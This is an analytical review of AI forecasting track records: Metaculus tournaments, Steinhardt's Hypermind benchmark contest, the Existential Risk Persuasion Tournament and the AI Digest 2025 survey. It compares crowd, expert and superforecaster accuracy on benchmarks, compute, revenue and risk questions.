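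Here *x* is the actual answer, *f*(*x*) is the probability density the crowd gave it, and *u*(*x*) is the density a uniform forecast would give it. A score of zero means the crowd tied with the uniform forecast, not that it was perfect, as zero would mean in the simpler log score. Each extra point means the crowd put twice as much probability near the actual answer.

The average was 0.701, which means the crowd typically put about 1.6 times as much probability near the answer as a uniform forecast would have. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance and, despite the prize money, had done worse than usual for the site. He suggested that the questions might have been harder or might have attracted fewer or less careful forecasts.

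Part of the gap may be due to how early the questions closed. Muehlbacher, the Metaculus researcher, pointed out in reply to Prieto that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site and makes a good final score harder to get. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

The permitted range of answers also affects the score. Doubling the range halves *u*(*x*), which adds one point even if the forecast stays the same. If ranges elsewhere on the site were typically 2.8 times as wide relative to forecasters' uncertainty, that alone would account for the gap between 0.701 and 2.17.

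About 70% of the forecasts, or roughly 48 of 69, beat the uniform distribution, slightly more often than the perfect forecast does in Muehlbacher's dice example. On average, the forecasts scored modestly better than the uniform distribution.

Prieto found no sign that scores got worse as the time between closing and resolution grew. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points per unit of time. But if the unit was a day, the interval allows for a loss of up to 0.7 points per year, about as large as the crowd's average score. The tournament is therefore weak evidence on whether accuracy falls with longer horizons. Scores also did not improve with the number of forecasters, perhaps because 25 people already provide most of the benefit of a crowd.

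### Errors in opposite directions

The tournament's more influential result is about the direction of the errors. For each question, Prieto found where the outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd had given a 30% chance to a benchmark score of 80 or less, and the score was 80, the outcome was at the 30th percentile. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If forecasters consistently underestimate progress, too many outcomes fall in the high percentiles.

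Across all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly enough that he found no evidence of bias. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, at any percentile, between the share of outcomes that fell below it and the share expected to. With 69 independent questions, this gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss a moderate bias.

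Opposite biases can also cancel out when results are pooled. Suppose half the outcomes fall evenly across the top half of the crowd's distributions and the other half fall evenly across the bottom half. The pooled results would look perfectly calibrated, even if the crowd was wrong in a predictable direction on every question.

The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The difference between its errors on benchmarks and those on the other categories was statistically significant, though the evidence was slightly weaker for economics.

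The overestimates were often large. When the crowd expected too much progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, outcomes should fall in the higher range four times as often as in the lower one.

Prieto mentions that this could mean AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the rest of the world lag behind. He has doubts, because he isn't sure that the other indicators measure AI progress. The supercomputer questions used the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful machines. As far as he could tell, those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of preprints posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how quickly a field is growing.

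Eli Lifland, who entered both contests, made this kind of error. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he recalls extending the trend in paper counts without allowing for the time of year. He came 15th overall and thought the tournament mainly tested how well people could turn a trend into a probability distribution.

The biggest misses on computing power came from jumps in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Both causes were temporary, so the misses are weak evidence of a lasting tendency to overestimate. Prieto also says his analysis partly overlaps with earlier analyses of Metaculus questions, so his results may not be fully independent of theirs.

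The finding on benchmarks was better supported, but it comes from one period. Most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto, when asked how much of the pattern was real, said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. He did not assume this would continue, since forecasters might have learned from the experience, as he had. Metaculus then opened a question on whether its crowd would keep underestimating benchmark progress.

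### The smaller predecessor

Metaculus ran an earlier set of AI questions in a separate section of its site in late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Prieto found 34 resolved questions, 23 yes/no and 11 continuous.

This group's average score on the continuous questions was 1.766, meaning it put about 3.4 times as much probability near the answer as a uniform forecast would have. These forecasts showed no evidence of bias in either direction, though there were too few questions to check benchmarks separately. The forecasts on the yes/no questions may have been too cautious. Prieto's best estimate implies that events given a 70% chance should have been given about 85%, but the uncertainty range included perfect calibration.

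The small group of selected forecasters scored about one point better on average than the larger open crowd, but the two groups answered different questions. The small group's average of 1.766 comes from only 11 answers, and its standard error is roughly 0.4 if those scores varied as much as the tournament's did. The gap is probably too large to be luck alone, though easier questions could explain it as well as better forecasters could.

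### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

The most often cited contest had far fewer questions. In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned six questions from Hypermind. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on Steinhardt's blog Bounded Regret, describes two as geopolitical and four as concerning future capabilities. Each capability question asked for the best result on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

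Two of the four benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the model has to write out an answer to each. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how accurately image classifiers label pictures that someone has altered to fool them.

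Results for the first year were as follows.

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters' largest error was on MATH. The best system had scored 6.9% when they started. They expected a gain of about 6 points, but the actual gain was 43. They considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They had not expected accuracy to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

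The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If it had published a day later, the previous record of about 7% would have stood, and the crowd's forecast for MATH would have been scored as slightly too high. The crowd would still have been badly wrong about how soon such a system was possible.

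Small prizes and a restrictive interface may have made the forecasts worse. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark over four years, which Steinhardt calculated to be about $20 per participant for each yearly question. The prizes grew over time, so the 2022 questions probably paid less. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and Lifland complained about this before any results came in. He later thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH he had not reached the limit, and he was fairly sure the result would have surprised him anyway.

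Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of MATH results in 2026. They worked without Hypermind's limits. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, which makes it hard to blame the miss on Hypermind's interface or on careless entrants.

Lifland blamed his errors on underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and on giving too little weight to the speed of progress on earlier language benchmarks. On one of them, SuperGLUE, AI systems had passed human performance in about a year and a half.

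### The forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group forecasting results on MATH and MMLU, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

For MATH, the group started from the trend in accuracy, which had risen by about 2.9 points per month since March 2021 and would reach 85% by June 2023 at that pace. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so the group assumed 60% of the earlier pace and got 71%. They then listed specific ways to improve on Minerva, such as a better method for choosing among its many attempted answers, and reached 71% again. Steinhardt raised this to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%, which he left unchanged because it was already close to the Metaculus forecast.

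| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | About 82% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MATH, all three medians were within 6 points of the outcome, with Hypermind's too low and the other two too high. On MMLU, Hypermind's median was about 14 points too low. Steinhardt had warned at the time that this forecast looked wrong. The best overall system had scored 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the test. He calculated that a system combining the strengths of both would score 74.2%, more than Hypermind's crowd expected after another year of progress.

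Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked himself and Metaculus about equal at the top and Hypermind last. He placed the AI experts and superforecasters from the 2022 tournament in between, although they had made no forecasts for 2023 and he had to judge them by other means. Hypermind's crowd did worse despite having more information, as its questions stayed open for about a month after Steinhardt and Metaculus made the forecasts he compared.

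This ranking reversed his impression from 2022, when he had guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. He had relied on his own expectations and on informal conversations, because hardly any researchers had written their predictions down. He now thought that experts could forecast well if they had some practice and a reason to be accurate, but added that those who volunteer forecasts may be unusually good at it.

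His own forecast and the Metaculus forecast don't count as two separate successes, since he had adjusted one towards the other. He also had the final say on unclear cases for the MATH question while forecasting it himself, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

The rules had a large effect here too. The record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics. Their paper also reported a method that raised accuracy by about 10 more points, but it did not count because the researchers had used forbidden data in training. Weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a GPT-4 able to run code, and readers argued about whether the rules allowed that. Under slightly different rules, the outcome could have been near 80%, and the Metaculus forecast would have been too low instead of too high.

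Steinhardt partly made up for the lack of outcomes by also checking his reasons. He had listed most of the improvements that mattered and estimated roughly how much each would add. He had forgotten that newer models would have more training data, and that a new system could be worse than Minerva in some respects. He called his reasoning on MATH "good but not great". Such a check can show whether a forecaster was right for the wrong reasons, but Steinhardt was again checking his own work.

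### What four related benchmarks can show

If the Hypermind crowd had been well calibrated and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of at least two results falling outside the 90% intervals in 2022 would have been

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

That is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, but MATH and MMLU both test language models, and the same advances tend to raise both scores. If the two forecasts always missed together, the chance would be about 11%. The calculation also doesn't account for the size of a miss, and the MATH result was so far outside the forecast that it would be reason to suspect overconfidence by itself.

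The evidence that forecasters lean in one direction is weaker. Three of the four benchmarks improved faster than the crowd's median forecast. If the crowd were unbiased and the questions independent, at least three would do so about 31% of the time. The exception, adversarial CIFAR-10, was the only benchmark that measured robustness. Steinhardt worried that safety might be advancing more slowly than capabilities, but one benchmark is very little evidence for that.

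The second year added two outcomes, both from GPT-4's results. Steinhardt acknowledged that his success was based on two questions. Hypermind's median was too low on both, so its crowd seems to have kept underestimating language models. Metaculus was too high on one and too low on the other.

Later accounts often omit these distinctions. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and grant-maker, cited the contest on the blog Planned Obsolescence as leading evidence that progress in language models had surprised nearly everyone. She called the Hypermind entrants superforecasters. Some may have been, but the contest was open to the public, and Steinhardt later remarked that these forecasters did not seem very good at AI questions or had not tried hard enough.

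*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of risks from AI, reports that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in 2023 and cites Steinhardt's own percentiles as evidence. But the MATH result was at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly too much progress. He underestimated progress only on MMLU, where the result was at his 66th percentile, and both results were well within the range he expected.

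In both contests, forecasters in 2021 underestimated progress on AI benchmarks over the next year or two. However, the contests cover almost the same period, so the same rapid improvement in language models could have caused both results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts of other benchmarks for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the outcomes, so the earlier underestimates may reflect that period more than a general tendency to underestimate benchmark progress.

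## Superforecasters and domain experts in the same tournament

Steinhardt could only guess how AI experts would have done in his contest. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions. The tournament was mainly about the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100, which nobody can score yet, but the organisers also asked many shorter-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups on them.

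### How the tournament worked

Ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to this subject. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Their research group therefore let participants earn money not only for forecasting nearer-term events correctly, but also for arguments that persuaded others and for guessing what other participants would forecast, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 blog essay.

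The organisers used that last method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions that will not resolve for decades. If a participant privately puts some risk at 5% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%, the payment depends on how close 0.5% is to the real median. This gives people a reason to work out which arguments others will find convincing, and the organisers can pay them within months, but a participant can score perfectly by predicting a median that is wrong.

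*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. Forecasting ended after the fourth stage, on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

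The tournament paid participants much better than Steinhardt's contest did. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Participants would also receive a training module that had improved accuracy in a randomised trial. However, they had to spread their effort over 59 questions. The later count of 172 is probably higher because many questions required forecasts for several different years.

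Accounts also differ on the size of the two groups. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament's full report gives 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Its breakdown of the experts does sum to 80: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

The organisers looked for experts at university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and two analysts selected experts based on their publications and work history. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism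 movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were unusually interested in catastrophe, so their forecasts may differ from those of a random sample of AI researchers.

### Four surprises about AI

The institute singled out four AI outcomes. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

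| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

On questions with a number or a date as the answer, participants gave five points on a distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the Forecasting Research Institute must have calculated these percentages afterwards. The institute does not explain the calculation in its summary of the results. Each figure is probably the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, of a gold medal at least as early.

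On that reading, the MATH result fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th of the experts'. The experts did fairly well on QuALITY, where the result was only slightly above their median. Of the eight forecasts in the table, only the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold would put the outcome outside a 90% interval. None of the others missed as badly as the Hypermind crowd did on MATH in 2022, but all eight underestimated progress.

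The probability of "at least this good" is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it doesn't penalise overestimates. Someone certain that AI systems would score 100% on all three benchmarks by the deadline would get a perfect 100% in the first three rows, despite being wrong every time. Here the experts were probably closer to the truth as well as less surprised, since both groups gave the outcomes less than a 50% chance. But CRPS would give a fairer comparison, because it penalises errors in both directions.

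Participants underestimated progress on MATH even though they had seen Minerva's big jump with four months of the tournament left. Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a Metaculus question, resolved at 94.8%. On QuALITY, Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress. elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), which covered the harder part of the test, resolved at 69.7, while the crowd's forecast was 80.6. The tournament may have used a different measure, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that forecasters always underestimate AI progress.

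*The Extinction Tournament* quotes the organisers' 2023 report, which found little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts of 2030 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The groups seem to have disagreed mostly about how quickly scores would rise.

### Equal accuracy over 38 questions

The experts' lead disappears across all 38 resolved questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would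 put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile.

Results on climate technology help to explain the tie.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. On carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual figure, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but AI advanced faster than either group had forecast.

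One possible explanation is that people who work on a technology expect more from it than outsiders do, which helps their scores when the technology does well and hurts them when it doesn't. Six outcomes in two fields can't establish that, and the AI experts and the climate experts were different people. Still, the experts rank first in the AI table and the order is reversed in the climate table, so the AI results alone don't justify ranking experts above superforecasters in general.

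### Why simple rules are hard to beat

Individual participants failed to beat the "no change" and trend rules despite spending months on the questions, but such rules have a large advantage on the kinds of question used in the tournament.

Take ten questions about dramatic events, each with a real chance of 2%. The "no change" rule gives every event 0%. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of the ten happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A forecaster who correctly said 2% each time gets 0.0004 and loses. Even over thousands of such questions, the forecaster's advantage would be tiny:

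Rule: expected Brier = 0.02

Forecaster who says 2%: expected Brier = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196

Forecaster who says 10%: expected Brier = (0.10 − 0.02)² + 0.0196 = 0.026

So a forecaster has to be very good at estimating small probabilities to beat the rule, and slightly overestimating them is enough to do worse than it. This is partly due to the choice of score, since the log score would give the rule a ruinous penalty the first time one of the events happened.

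The trend rule is hard to beat when a quantity changes slowly. Suppose a quantity has grown by one percentage point a year, give or take a few tenths. After two years, the rule will usually be off by less than half a point. A forecaster who expects a new policy to double the growth rate will be off by about two points if the policy has no effect. Forecasters can do better than the rule only if they know of a coming change, and over two years there often isn't one.

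The median of all participants' forecasts did better than the individuals by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. This is probably because combining forecasts doesn't remove an error that the whole group shares. If a group's forecasts are one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of two points, an individual's squared error averages 5 (1² for the shared error plus 2² for the scatter). The median of a large group removes nearly all of the scatter, which leaves a squared error of about 1. If the trend rule's squared error is also 1, the median is five times better than the individuals by this measure but no better than the rule.

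Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths showed a similar pattern. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested several teams' forecasts for the United States and found that no team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead. Some teams did beat it three and four weeks ahead, particularly in the first wave. An equally weighted combination of all the forecasts was among the best performers. If the same pattern holds in the tournament, people will have a better chance of beating simple statistical rules on the questions that resolve in 2030, but findings about deaths weeks ahead may not apply to technology years ahead.

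The rules' overall scores don't show that they predicted AI well. The "no change" rule would have predicted a score near 50% on the MATH benchmark and missed the Olympiad gold. A few large misses on AI affect an overall score less when they are averaged with dozens of questions on which little happened.

### Whether the AI results favour the experts

The AI results are stronger evidence for the experts if the four outcomes were independent. In that case, the experts gave the combination about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, before rounding), and someone who started out undecided about which group to trust on AI would become about 98% confident in the experts.

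The outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised scores on all three benchmarks and contributed to the Olympiad result. If all four outcomes came from one underlying development, the combined evidence is equivalent to only about one of the ratios in the table, between roughly 2 and 4. The same undecided person would then be between 68% and 79% confident in the experts. The right confidence level is probably closer to this range than to 98%.

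The Olympiad question also has the bias that affected Metaculus's date questions. It could be scored by 2025 only because the gold medal came early. If AI systems had failed, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their caution. Forecasts of the record cost of training an AI model have a similar bias, because they can be proved too low at any time but can't be proved too high until the deadline. *The Extinction Tournament* noted in 2023 that a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4 already exceeded the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem because their dates were fixed.

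The tournament had only 32 AI experts, and Hadshar reports that just nine of them forecast the date of an "advanced AI" system and five answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. About 30 superforecasters answered each question. The median of five forecasts is the middle answer, so if turnout on the benchmark questions was similar, replacing one or two experts could have changed the figures noticeably.

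In addition, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more committed to the subject than those who left, or just less busy.

Participants disagreed about how much the experts knew. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. In his account, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Another participant, who disagreed with McCluskey about the danger, complained that the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning. According to the organisers' report, the experts included well-published AI researchers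 from leading labs, so the two men's groups may by chance have included few of them, or the researchers may not have posted much.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's contest as evidence that machine learning researchers improved while superforecasters kept underestimating progress on benchmarks. But the contest did not properly sample either group, so it adds little to the tournament's results.

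This evidence is a reason to lean towards AI experts on how fast benchmark scores will rise over the next two or three years. It isn't enough to rank them above superforecasters on AI in general, let alone on other subjects.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

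Accuracy did not settle the matter either, because the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

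The data showed no link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. This undercuts the popular arguments that superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk should prevail because they have proved their accuracy, or that experts' higher estimates should prevail because superforecasters badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

But a missing correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even with all 169 people included, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Luck in the accuracy scores also hides any real relationship:

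Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to skill)

If the true correlation between forecasting skill and low risk estimates were 0.3, and a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.15, which is barely large enough to detect. The scores also come from only 38 questions, many on topics like hydrogen prices, so they may be a poor measure of anyone's judgement of AI.

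The risk estimates are also noisy. In Hadshar's figures, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, almost the same date. When the organisers asked the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the answers were six orders of magnitude lower. Superforecasters and experts are presumably less sensitive to wording, though nobody knows by how much.

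A more basic reason why accuracy might not separate the camps is that their short-run forecasts may be similar. Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If so, the two camps will be about equally accurate over the next two years, whichever is right about 2100. The paper's explanation for the extreme long-run forecasts is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The people most convinced of AI risk also overestimated other participants' long-run estimates.

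Faster progress on benchmarks would not close the gap by itself. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about what happens after AGI exists, and a score on MATH is little evidence about that. The organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most had not changed their minds.

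More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he says so, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he doesn't.

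## One-year-ahead surveys and expert panels since 2024

Three years after participants made their forecasts, the 2022 tournament had produced only a handful of results on AI. Two newer projects are meant to produce results faster. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed its readers on where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, started a monthly panel of experts. The survey's organisers have scored nearly all of its questions, and respondents did well on benchmarks and worse on almost everything else. Most of the panel's forecasts are still open, and the few that actual results have already passed are not representative of the rest.

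### Who answered the AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that 421 people took between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest ran it with the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They recruited participants through Twitter, a mailing list and personal contacts, and every question was optional.

The respondents were unrepresentative of both forecasters and AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, but four-fifths of those had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would turn out extremely badly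 for humanity. They were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how a broader group would have done.

### Five benchmarks

The benchmark questions covered FrontierMath and four other tests of skills that might help to automate AI research. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine learning problems. A score of 0 matches the supplied starting code, a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, and higher scores are possible. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has simple jobs on an ordinary computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.

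| Benchmark | Score shown at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. The "no change" rule, which individuals in the 2022 tournament had failed to beat, would have missed by 40 points. The trend rule would in principle have been harder to beat, but three of the four benchmarks were less than nine months old when the survey opened and had little trend to extend.

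Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast. If forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, four or more outcomes would be above the median 19% of the time, and the gaps on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were tiny. The table is therefore weak evidence that forecasters still underestimate benchmark scores, and it shows no miss like the one on MATH in 2022.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left and found two likely causes. Some people had stressed how hard the tasks were without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores because this would invite scrutiny. The starting figure was also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%, 10 points above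 the score respondents saw. If respondents had added the same expected gain of 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error.

### The effect of o3

Part-way through the survey, around 20 December, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, so the survey is also a rough natural experiment on how one piece of news changes people's forecasts.

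The o3 announcement raised this crowd's forecasts sharply. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but these must be percentage points, because o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median.)

The combined median of 40%, very close to the outcome of 40.7%, therefore blends the forecasts of one group that was far too low and a larger group that was somewhat too high. The survey would have produced another large underestimate of AI progress on FrontierMath if it had closed in mid-December, and an overestimate that people would now cite as hype if it had opened in January. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters answered the same question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December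 31st 2025?*, and their latest estimate was 42.4%.

The later group's overestimate is partly understandable, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the year-end figure came from Epoch AI, whose highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer also overestimated, predicting in May 2025 that the year-end score would clearly exceed 50%, and later attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3.

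SWE-bench Verified has a similar history. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents reasoned that scores climb quickly from that level, so the benchmark would be near its ceiling of about 90% within a year. But Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the 71.7%, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed only one. The best score that counted in December was 62%, so anyone who started from 72% started 10 points too high.

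### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Four questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rates its own models' dangerous capabilities, before safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical.

| Would OpenAI report a higher risk level? | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
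| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Not scored, as OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score over the three scored questions is 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. Without the question in the third row, it would be 0.141. In May 2025 the organisers expected to declare that question ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked biological risk, but they later resolved it as a yes. Many respondents had argued that models were unlikely to devise truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. However, the high level also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

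Forecasters underestimated revenue by the largest proportion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The forecast was again too low partly because the starting figure was out of date. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes some 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew 4.8 times in the year. Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred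 to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and the others were too vague to tell.

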